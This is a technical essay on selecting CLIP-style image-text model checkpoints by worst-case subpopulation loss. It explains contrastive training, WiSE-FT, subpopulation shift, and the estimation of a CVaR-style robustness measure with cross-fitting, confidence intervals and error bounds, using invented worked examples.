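# Choosing CLIP-style image-text models by their performance on the worst subgroup

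## Image-text models, subgroups and the release decision

CLIP-style models are image-recognition systems that learn from pictures and their captions. Each has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image or a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers). Training moves the vector of an image towards the vector of its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the OpenAI model they are named after, CLIP, which is short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Developers use these models to sort images into classes, with or without further training. They usually have several to choose from, because different training data, settings or stopping points each produce a different checkpoint (a particular set of trained weights). Someone has to choose a checkpoint for release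 before anyone has seen the images it will be used on.

The usual guide is average accuracy, the share of held-out images that a checkpoint classifies correctly, but the candidates' scores are often very close. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, trained a CLIP model further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, at two learning rates (the size of the steps in training). The two resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet's own test images, but by as much as 8 points on images from other sources, such as sketches, paintings and objects in unusual scenes.

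Two checkpoints can also be equally accurate overall on a single collection of images, even though one makes most of its mistakes on pictures from one region. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) start with a practitioner in this situation, who has past data and several models that perform similarly on average, and wants the one that will do well across all subgroups of future data.

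### Learning from captions

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained on them in batches. From a batch of N pairs the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, all scaled to length one. The product of an image vector and a text vector is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This gives an N × N table of similarities, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches everywhere else. Each row of the table poses a multiple-choice question (which of these captions belongs to this image?), and each column poses the reverse. Writing s_ij for the similarity of image i and caption j, the training loss is

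$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ, the temperature, is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. Lowering L means raising the similarities on the diagonal relative to the rest. Batches were very large, 32,768 pairs each, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions to compete with the right one.

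This loss weights every pair equally, regardless of subgroup, so kinds of image that are common on the web contribute most of the sum. Radford and colleagues roughly balanced their collection by taking at most 20,000 pairs for each of 500,000 search queries, but they drew the basic query list from words in the English Wikipedia. This balancing evens out topics to some degree, but it does not directly balance where the photographs come from or whose houses they show.

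A trained model can classify without seeing a single labelled example of the task, which is what zero-shot classification means. The user writes each class name into a short sentence, or prompt, of the form "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector t(c). The image encoder turns the image x into a vector v(x), and the predicted class is the one whose text vector is most similar. The same similarities also give probabilities:

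$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v(x),t(c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(\cos(v(x),t(c'))/\tau\big)}$$

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy also depends on how the prompts are worded. A bare class name can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" is both a bird and a machine), and putting the name into a sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the text vectors of 80 differently worded prompts added another 3.5 points. A zero-shot classifier therefore consists of a checkpoint and a list of prompts, and changing either gives a different classifier. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak on some specialised tasks, including classifying satellite images and detecting tumours.

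### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Where labelled examples exist, developers can fine-tune a model by continuing to train it on the task itself. They can train only a linear classifier on top of the image encoder's vectors, leaving the encoder unchanged, or train all the weights end to end. Wortsman and colleagues did both with the CLIP model that Radford and colleagues had found to perform best. End-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on five other test sets with the same kinds of object from different sources or in different styles.

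Their remedy, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembling for fine-tuning), is almost embarrassingly simple. Take the weights θ₀ of the zero-shot model and the weights θ₁ of its fine-tuned version, and average them number by number:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

(Wortsman and colleagues write α for the coefficient λ, but α has another meaning in the literature on subpopulations.) With λ = 0.5, the averaged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five other datasets, better than either original model on both. It takes no extra compute to run because it is a single set of weights.

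Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. In WiSE-FT, the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and Wortsman and colleagues observed that accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. They did not fully explain why, or how to find the best λ for a particular target, and they recommend 0.5 when nothing more is known. Each value of λ gives another checkpoint without more training, so WiSE-FT complicates model choice by adding candidates. The gains above are in average accuracy on whole test sets, so they don't show accuracy on the subgroups within each set. Li and colleagues later applied their worst-case measure to a WiSE-FT version of CLIP, on satellite images.

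### When only the mix changes

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of subgroups between the evaluation data and the data the model receives in use. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe both data sets as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. If p_g is the share of group g and a_g is the accuracy on it, average accuracy is the sum of p_g × a_g, which can change a lot even if every a_g stays the same.

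Suppose that a developer has two checkpoints for recognising household objects and validates them on photographs of which 80% come from cities and 20% from villages. In use, the mix turns out to be 40% city and 60% village. (The numbers are invented.)

| | City accuracy | Village accuracy | Average at 80/20 | Average at 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 72% |
| Checkpoint B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 82% |

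The checkpoints tie in validation because 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 and 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 80 both equal 84. They end up ten points apart because the mix of photographs changes, while each checkpoint's accuracy on each kind of photograph stays the same. B is ahead when cities supply less than 80% of the images and A is ahead when they supply more, so a developer who knew the future mix could calculate which checkpoint would do better. Without knowing the mix, a developer needs a cautious rule. The most cautious, given by Yang and colleagues, is to judge a model by its accuracy on the worst possible mix. An average is never lower than its lowest component, so the worst mix consists entirely of the model's worst group, and the rule amounts to comparing models by their worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues soften this rule by considering only subpopulations above a chosen size.

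Average accuracy is least informative about small groups. In the version of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group has 506 of the 167,093 training images. On data with the same proportions, misclassifying every image in that group would lower a classifier's average accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

Real shifts are more complicated than the table. Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types, and a data set may show several at once: (1) a misleading cue, such as a background, may go with a class in training but not in use; (2) an attribute may be rare in training; (3) a class may be rare in training; or (4) an attribute may be missing from training altogether, in which case reweighting the old data can't make up for its absence. The table also assumes that village photographs stay the same in kind. If the villagers buy new phones,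 accuracy within the group may change too, and if it does, the sum will be wrong.

### Accuracy, loss and temperature

Accuracy depends only on whether a classifier's top choice is correct. Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability p that the classifier gave to the true class, and equals −ln p. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A handful of very confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average loss.

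Accuracy and loss can rank models differently. On one set of satellite images, Li and colleagues reported two models where the more accurate one (61% against 59%) also had the higher, and therefore worse, loss (2.78 against 2.44).

Temperature is one source of such disagreements. Dividing all the similarities by the same positive τ doesn't change their order, so the top choice and the accuracy stay the same, but the probabilities change. For example, if an image's similarities to three class prompts are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20, the probabilities at τ = 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allowed, are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. At τ = 0.02 they are about 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The higher temperature raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.34 if the top choice is right, and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.34 if the second choice is right.

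We can apply this to checkpoint A from the table. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every image has these same three similarities and that the right answer is the runner-up whenever the top choice is wrong.

| Checkpoint A | City loss | Village loss | Average loss at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| τ = 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Doubling the temperature lowers the loss on the worse group, halves the gap between the groups and raises the average loss, but it doesn't change the predicted class of any photograph. A developer who chose by loss on the worst group would prefer τ = 0.02, and the people in the villages would get the same answers as before. The change may still be useful if the system passes doubtful images to a human, because well-calibrated probabilities matter there. But a lower loss on a subgroup is not by itself evidence that the model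 recognises more of that subgroup's images. Comparing two checkpoints by cross-entropy mixes calibration and recognition unless someone has first tuned the temperature of each.

### One known task, or many unknown ones

So far the developer has known what the model is for. In Li and colleagues' satellite example, each image has one of 62 land-use categories, a date, a location and a measure of cloud cover. The developer can list subgroups by region, year or category, compute a score for each, and argue about which matter. The developer also knows what is being evaluated, because the classes and the final classifier are part of the deployed system.

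Developers often release general weights instead, for others to build on. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) note in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* that systems for image generation, video understanding, segmentation and visual question-answering inherit CLIP encoders or use their vectors. Current families include Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 on a data mixture with de-biasing techniques and report improved fairness. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) classes the core version of Perception Encoder as CLIP-style. MetaCLIP 2, which *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes as built around worldwide data, is still among the candidates in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). The developers of *TIPSv2* (2026)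 accept weaker ImageNet classification in exchange for general-purpose capability.

The standard way to evaluate models for open-ended use is to average their scores over many tasks. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, average each model's scores on 38 classification and retrieval tasks, from satellite imagery to cancerous tissue. Models can nearly tie on such averages too. Char and colleagues trained three models of quite different sizes that averaged 37.7%, 37.9% and 38.1% over 30 zero-shot tasks. Like the 80/20 mix of photographs, an average over tasks reflects a choice of proportions. It weights every task equally, but no particular user has that mix of tasks. Each task's score is usually itself an average, which hides differences between subgroups.

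Subgroup testing is harder for general image-text weights because most of the information that defines a subgroup is missing. Yang and colleagues define groups by combining attributes with class labels, but general weights have no fixed list of classes, and future users' images have no metadata yet. The phrase "at least 20% of the data" has no clear meaning until someone specifies whose data it refers to. The group with the worst results on naming household objects may not have the worst results on retrieving captions, so a developer has to choose the tasks and groups together and defend both choices.

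Users then write their own prompts or fine-tune the model on their own images, at a learning rate they choose. In the ImageNet experiment of Wortsman and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone shifted accuracy on unfamiliar images by up to 8 points. Subgroup scores published with the weights describe only the released checkpoint, tested with the developer's prompts.

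## Measuring loss on the worst subpopulation of a given size

Once a developer has chosen a task and a list of prompts, every candidate checkpoint has a loss on every validation image. The developer must then reduce these thousands of losses to one number per checkpoint. The worst group's score may depend on only a handful of images. Li and colleagues instead measure the highest average loss on any subpopulation above a minimum size.

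The developer first chooses the core attributes Z, such as region, year or a patient's age. For each value of Z, the conditional risk is the model's expected loss on cases with that value:

$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta(X),Y)\mid Z\big]$$

Here X is the image, Y is its true class, θ is the classifier and ℓ is the loss. If Z is the region, μ(Africa) is the average loss on images from Africa. ℓ can be any loss. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, μ is an error rate.

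### Every subpopulation above a minimum share

Let P be the distribution of Z in the evaluation data. A subpopulation Q has a share of at least α if we can split the data into Q and a remainder Q′, with Q taking up a fraction a that is no smaller than α:

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha=\{\,Q : P=aQ+(1-a)Q' \ \text{for some } a\ge\alpha \text{ and some } Q'\,\}$$

This amounts to a cap: no value of Z can be more than 1/α times as common in Q as it is in P. With α = 0.20, a kind of image that makes up 5% of the data can make up at most 25% of the subpopulation. The worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest average that the cap allows:

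$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}[\mu(Z)]$$

At α = 1, the only eligible subpopulation is the whole data set, so W₁ is the ordinary average loss. Lowering α makes more subpopulations eligible, so W_α stays the same or rises.

There are infinitely many subpopulations of size α, but the worst one consists of the cases with the highest conditional risk, taken in descending order until they add up to a share α. W_α is therefore the average of the highest α share of conditional risks. In finance this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk, and an investor might use it to measure a portfolio's average loss on its worst 5% of days.

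*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) had already proposed a way to train models to minimize loss on the worst subpopulation of a given size. Li and colleagues point out that the full version of this method solves a problem with n² variables at every training step, where n is the number of examples. They aim only to evaluate a finished model, which they can do even for large neural networks.

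### Two models and four groups

Suppose that Z divides the data into four groups and that two models have the following conditional risks. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group | Share of data | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 15% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5% | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Model A has the lower average loss:

- A: 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 6.0 = 1.70
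- B: 0.50 × 1.6 + 0.30 × 1.7 + 0.15 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 1.735

Now take α = 0.20. For both models the worst 20% of the data consists of groups 3 and 4, which have shares of 15% and 5%:

- A: (0.15 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 6.0) / 0.20 = 3.75
- B: (0.15 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 2.5) / 0.20 = 2.125

The average picks A and the worst case picks B. The choice of 0.20 is not doing much work here, as other values of α show:

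| α | W_α of model A | W_α of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.735 |
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 1.87 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.20 | 3.75 | 2.125 |
| 0.05 | 6.00 | 2.50 |

A is ahead only when α is above about 0.94, that is, when the subpopulation has to include nearly everyone.

However, B gives a higher loss than A to groups 1 and 2, which together make up 80% of the data. Li and colleagues connect their measure to the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle maximises the welfare of the worst-off group, and they treat loss as the resource to be shared out. Someone who cares mainly about the total loss would choose A, and calculating W_α can't settle whether the total or the worst-off group should matter more.

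In practice we compute W_α from an equivalent formula, known as the dual, which replaces the search over subpopulations with a search over a single number η:

$$W_\alpha=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}$$

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of η as a cutoff. On any subpopulation the average loss is at most η plus the average excess over η, and because of the cap that excess is at most 1/α times its value in the whole data. So every η gives an upper bound on W_α. The bound is exact when η is the cutoff that separates the worst α share from the rest.

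For model A at α = 0.20, setting η = 1 gives 1 + 0.70/0.20 = 4.5, which is too high. Setting η = 1.5 gives the right answer, 1.5 + 0.45/0.20 = 3.75. Every η from 1.5 to 3 gives the same answer, because it separates groups 3 and 4 from the others. At η = 4 the bound is 4.5 again.

### The smallest size at which a model passes

Some developers will find it easier to name a maximum acceptable loss than a value of α. Li and colleagues define the robustness threshold α* as the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still within that maximum:

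$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha\le \bar\ell\,\}$$

A small α* is good because it means the model performs acceptably even on small subpopulations. If α* is large, the model can fail on a big part of the population.

Suppose that the maximum is 3. For model A we already know that the worst 20% has an average of 3.75, so we have to dilute it with cases from group 2, whose loss is 1.5. For α between 0.20 and 0.50 this gives

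$$W_\alpha=\frac{0.75+1.5(\alpha-0.20)}{\alpha}=1.5+\frac{0.45}{\alpha}$$

which equals 3 at α = 0.30. Model A therefore has α* = 0.30. Model B's loss is 2.5 even on its worst group, so it passes at every size and its α* is 0.

An auditor can turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model performs well on every subgroup above a chosen prevalence. The auditor only has to decide whether any such subgroup falls below the required level, without identifying the worst one or estimating its accuracy.

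### Fixed groups, intersections and continuous attributes

Worst-group accuracy, the more common measure, starts from a list of groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) has a typical version. For an attribute with two values and a task with two classes, the test data fall into four groups, and the score is the lowest of the four accuracies:

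$$\min_{(v,c)\in\{0,1\}^2}\ \frac{1}{|C(v,c)|}\sum_{i\in C(v,c)}\mathbf{1}\{\hat Y_i=Y_i\}$$

where C(v,c) contains the test cases with attribute value v and class c. With several attributes, the reported figure is the average of these minima.

Accuracy on the worst listed group is easy to understand, and the groups can be ones that people care about for legal or moral reasons. As Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Alpha and Prejudice*, it also limits inequality between the listed groups, because if the worst group has an accuracy of 80%, no two groups can be more than 20 points apart.

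But the result depends on how the developer divides the data into groups. If the developer of model A had recorded only two groups, one combining groups 1 and 3 and the other combining groups 2 and 4, the losses would be 1.46 and 2.14. Both are below the maximum of 3, even though the model still has a loss of 6 on a twentieth of the data. Such coarse groups are common. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a literature that relies mostly on divisions such as "white" and "non-white" or a few broad age bands, often because the data has no finer annotations.

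Checking one attribute at a time can miss high loss on intersections of attributes. Suppose a data set is split evenly between north and south and between day and night, with a quarter of the images in each of the four combinations. A model has a loss of 1 on northern day and southern night images, and a loss of 3 on the other two kinds. Its average loss is 2 for each region and 2 for each time of day, but with Z = (region, time), W at α = 0.5 is 3. A developer could list all the combinations by hand, but ten attributes with four values each produce over a million, most of which would contain no images. Computing W_α requires no such list, because it adds the high-risk combinations together until they reach the required size.

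*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) splits continuous attributes at the median or into quartiles to form fixed groups for evaluation. If a model does badly on both the youngest and the oldest people, a median split puts one of these groups in each half, and the two halves may look equally good. If Z is age itself, the conditional risk is a function of age, and the worst 20% of the population can include both the youngest and the oldest people.

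Using W_α still requires choosing which attributes to include in Z. If Z leaves out skin tone, W_α reflects differences by skin tone only to the extent that the listed attributes capture them. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) similarly proves that minimising the worst loss over the annotated groups during training gives no direct control over the loss on a group that the annotations omit.

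### Choosing the minimum share

One way to set α is to pick a proxy group, on which the model clearly needs to perform well, and use that group's share of the data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with warfarin, a common blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can have serious side effects. Their data cover 4,788 patients whose doses clinicians had found by trial and error. If we want good predictions for patients aged 50 or older of every race, the proxy group is the smallest racial group within that age range. It makes up 5% of the data, so α = 5%.

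The proxy group is used only to set the size. W₀.₀₅ covers every subpopulation of at least 5% that can be defined using Z, including combinations of genes, age and medication that nobody listed. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. If losses can't be negative, the loss on a group of 3% can be at most 5/3 of W₀.₀₅, since the group could be part of a 5% subpopulation whose other members have zero loss.

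Earlier research on these patients had found that a linear model predicted doses better on average than several more complex methods. Li and colleagues tested whether that held for the worst-off patients too. They compared linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z was the full set of patient features. Linear regression closely matched the other three across subpopulation sizes, even at 5%. However, all four did much worse on small subpopulations, with losses up to six times the average. The results therefore give no robustness reason to abandon the simplest model, but they hardly show that it is accurate enough to set doses.

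Privacy rules may prevent a developer from recording who belongs to the proxy group. Li, Yao and colleagues show that the developer can still estimate the group's share using coin flips, without any single answer revealing a participant's gender for certain. Each participant flips a coin and reports their gender truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If β is the share of "female" answers, the true share of women is 2β − 1/2, so if 40% answer "female", about 30% of participants are women.

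A smaller α protects smaller groups but needs more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the same kind of tail average for the software around AI agents. It shows that, in the worst case, the tail average takes about 1/α times as many observations as an ordinary mean, or 20 times as many at α = 5%. This doesn't account for having to estimate the conditional risks from data.

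### Worst cases that match no real group

The main objection to W_α is that it is too conservative, because the worst subpopulation may not correspond to any real group. Its members may have nothing in common except a high conditional risk. For a satellite-image model, they might be cloudy pictures of ports from one year and clear pictures of farms from another, and a customer is unlikely to send exactly that mixture.

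Even the four-group example has this problem. Model A's α* of 0.30 depends on a subpopulation that contains groups 3 and 4 and one third of group 2. If we allowed only whole groups and their combinations, the highest loss at a share of 30% or more would be 2.40, and A would pass. The difference comes from giving group 2 a fractional weight at the edge of the worst 30%. The tail average in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* also uses a fractional weight at the edge.

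*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) includes a related calculation that shows where the pessimism comes from. It considers a yes-or-no variable whose frequency may change separately within each of two outcome classes. The worst case pushes both frequencies to the edge of their allowed range, whether or not both extremes could plausibly occur together.

If W_α is low, every real group that is large enough also has a low loss, so it doesn't matter whether the worst subpopulation is a real group. If W_α is high, someone has to look at which cases make up the worst subpopulation before rejecting the model. Comparing models also requires looking at these cases, because two models may have different worst subpopulations, and the one with the lower W_α may still have a higher loss on a particular group.

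Li and colleagues concede that the measure may be overly conservative when Z has a natural geometry, and they leave measures for such cases to future research. Dates and places are a plausible example, since neighbouring years and regions often change together, but the worst subpopulation can include one without its neighbours. For now, they let the user choose Z. With the satellite images, they also define subpopulations by region and year alone instead of by all the metadata. The finest choice of Z is the image and its label together, which makes every image its own group and W_α the average of the largest individual losses. Li, Yao and colleagues use that average as an upper bound on the loss of the worst group when group labels are missing. This bound can be useless for error rates. If a classifier gets 40% of images wrong, the worst 20% of images are all mistakes, so the bound is 100%.

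Narrowing Z makes the worst case more believable, but it can never raise W_α, because any subpopulation defined with fewer attributes can also be defined with more. A developer can therefore get a better score by leaving out an inconvenient attribute, and a published W_α means little without the list of attributes used. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) offers a more disciplined way to exclude implausible shifts. The user specifies which variables' distributions must stay fixed and which may change, and the method finds the worst subpopulation under those restrictions. If the model does badly on that subpopulation, a warning label for users can describe it.

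A developer who doesn't want to rely on one value of α can also average W_α over several. Li and colleagues present this as a way to express which sizes matter most. The simplest version gives weight t to W_α and weight 1 − t to the ordinary average loss. With α = 0.20 and t = 0.5, model A scores 2.73 and model B scores 1.93. A has the lower score only if t is below about 0.02, so in this example even a small weight on the worst-off 20% favours B. Averaging makes the score less extreme, but it doesn't make the subpopulations any more real, so I consider the choice of Z the more serious reply.

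These averages also have a place in the theory of financial risk. A coherent risk measure is one that obeys four rules:

1. Mixing two sets of losses never gives a higher risk than the same mixture of their separate risks.
2. Lower losses everywhere never mean a higher risk.
3. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the risk.
4. Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.

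W_α satisfies all four. Li and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the losses is a worst case over weighted averages of W_α at different sizes.

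## Estimating the measure from validation data

In the four-group example, we knew the average loss of every group. A developer with real validation images observes only one loss per image, not the conditional risks that W_α depends on. If Z consists of longitude, latitude, year and cloud cover, almost no two images have the same value of Z, so the developer can't estimate the conditional risk at each value by averaging losses.

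Averaging the highest individual losses gives only an upper bound on W_α, and that bound can be far too high. For example, if Z is the region and a model's loss in every region is 0.1 on nine images out of ten and 5 on the tenth, W_α is 0.59 at every α, but the highest 10% of individual losses average 5. Sorting the images into small cells by Z and averaging within each cell isn't much better. A cell with only a few images may have a high average by chance, so picking the worst cells and using their averages on the same images overstates W_α.

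Li and colleagues instead use one part of the data to predict which images have a high risk and another part to measure the loss on those images.

### The procedure step by step

The developer starts with images that played no part in training the classifier, and computes the classifier's loss on each. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Split the images into K equal parts (folds) and set one fold aside.
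2. On the other folds, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, so a flexible regression with enough data approaches the conditional risk μ(Z). Any machine-learning method will do.
3. On the same folds, find the (1 − α) quantile of the fitted risks. With α = 0.20, this is the cutoff that 20% of the fitted risks exceed.
4. On the fold set aside, average the highest α share of fitted risks.
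5. Add a correction for the regression's errors, using the actual losses in that fold.
6. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the K results. Statisticians call this cross-fitting, and it lets every image contribute to the measurement.

Step 3 requires only values of Z, so a developer can use extra unlabelled images as long as Z doesn't include the class.

Let m be the number of images in fold k, μ̂ the regression from the other folds, q̂ its cutoff and ℓᵢ the actual loss on image i. The estimate from that fold is

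$$\hat W_k=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i}(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\}+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q\}\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big)$$

The part with the minimum is step 4 in dual form. On its own, it is the plug-in estimate, because it substitutes the fitted risks into the formula for W_α. The rest is the correction. Li and colleagues published the method in 2021 with two folds and no correction. The revised paper adds the correction and a confidence interval.

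### What the correction removes

Take model A from the four-group example again, with α = 0.20, and suppose that the regression is right on average but pulls the extremes towards the middle. To leave out sampling noise, we assume that the actual losses in each group average exactly to the true value. (The fitted risks are invented.)

| Group | Share of data | True average loss | Fitted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
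| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 15% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With a cutoff of 2, the regression flags groups 3 and 4:

- Plug-in estimate: (0.15 × 2.8 + 0.05 × 4.0) / 0.20 = 3.10
- Correction: (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2.0) / 0.20 = 0.65
- Corrected estimate: 3.10 + 0.65 = 3.75

The corrected estimate equals the true value, 3.75, even though all four fitted risks are wrong. When the flagged images make up a share α of the fold, the fitted risks cancel out of the formula and leave the average actual loss on the flagged images, so the regression only has to flag the right images.

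If the regression picks the wrong examples, the correction can't help. For example, if α = 0.15 and the regression gives group 4 a fitted risk of 1.2, it flags only group 3, and the corrected estimate is 3.0. The true worst 15% contains all of group 4 and two thirds of group 3, and its average loss is 4.0. Apart from sampling noise and errors in the cutoff, such mistakes lower the estimate and make the classifier look safer than it is, because no subpopulation with a share α has a higher average loss than W_α.

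Small errors in the regression have little effect on the estimate. If every fitted risk is within ε of the true risk, an image can fall on the wrong side of the cutoff only when its true risk is within about ε of the cutoff. The share of such images is roughly proportional to ε, and so is the error each one adds. The total error is therefore proportional to ε², so halving the regression's error divides it by four. By contrast, an error of ε in the tail can change the plug-in estimate by the full ε.

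### The confidence interval

For a 95% confidence interval, the developer takes the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, where n is the total number of images and σ̂² is the average over folds of

$$\hat\sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big((\hat\mu(Z)-\hat q)_+\big)+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat q\}(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\big)\Big]$$

One variance measures how much the fitted risks differ within the tail, and the other measures how far individual losses scatter around those risks. If losses vary as much in the tail as elsewhere, the interval at α = 0.05 is about 4.5 times as wide as the interval for the ordinary average.

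The interval rests on a central limit theorem. Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, under three main assumptions:

- The losses have finite variance, and the variance around the conditional risk is bounded.
- The fitted risks and the cutoff approach their targets faster than n^(−1/3), and the fitted risks do so at every value of Z at once.
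- The conditional risks are spread smoothly around the cutoff, with no large group of images sitting exactly on it.

The rate of n^(−1/3) is slower than the usual 1/√n, but it is fast enough with the correction, which leaves an error on the order of the rate squared. With a million images, n^(−1/3) is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001, well below 1/√n, which is 0.001. Without the correction, an error of 0.01 would be much larger than the interval's width.

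The assumption about the cutoff fails when Z has only a few possible values, as with region and year, because many images then share the same fitted risk. In the table above, the usual definition of a quantile puts the cutoff at 1.6, the fitted risk of group 2. The formula then flags half the data instead of a fifth, and the corrected estimate falls from 3.75 to 3.60. For a similar estimator, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* proposes adding a tiny random number to each fitted risk to break the ties. If these numbers lie between 0 and ε, the quantity being estimated changes by at most ε.

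### Error bounds for a finite number of images

A central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, and gives no warning of how many images a complicated Z requires. Li and colleagues therefore also prove two bounds for any fixed n. Both assume that losses and fitted risks lie between 0 and some maximum B, and both hold with probability at least 1 − 3δ for a δ of the developer's choice. One depends on the complexity of the family of regressions:

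$$|W_\alpha-\hat W_k|\le\frac{CB}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\|\bar\mu-\mu\|$$

Here C is a constant, μ̄ is the best regression in the family, and ‖μ̄ − μ‖ is its root-mean-square distance from the true conditional risk. The number r measures how easily the family can fit noise. If the family has VC dimension V (a standard measure of its flexibility), r is roughly (V/n) × ln(n/V). For 10,000 images, √r is about 0.08 when V = 10 and about 0.48 when V = 1,000. A large neural network can have a V far above n, which makes the bound uninformative.

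The other bound replaces complexity with prediction error:

$$|W_\alpha-\hat W_k|\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\big[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)\big]_+}+\|\bar\mu-\mu\|+CB\Big(\frac{2K\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right)$$

where Δ is the mean squared error in predicting losses on the fold set aside. The number of variables in Z doesn't appear in this bound, and nor does the size of the network. If a network predicts losses on new images nearly as well as the best one in its family, it doesn't matter that Z has hundreds of dimensions. Z could even be a written description of the image that a text encoder has turned into a vector. For comparison, when d is the dimension of Z, the training method of Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong has an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With d = 10, halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples.

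Both bounds grow as 1/α because the regression's errors may all fall in the tail. If the fitted risks are off by an average of 0.1 over all images, and all of that error is on the worst 5%, the average error there is 2. The confidence interval widens more slowly, roughly as 1/√α, because it reflects only the scatter of losses among the αn images in the tail.

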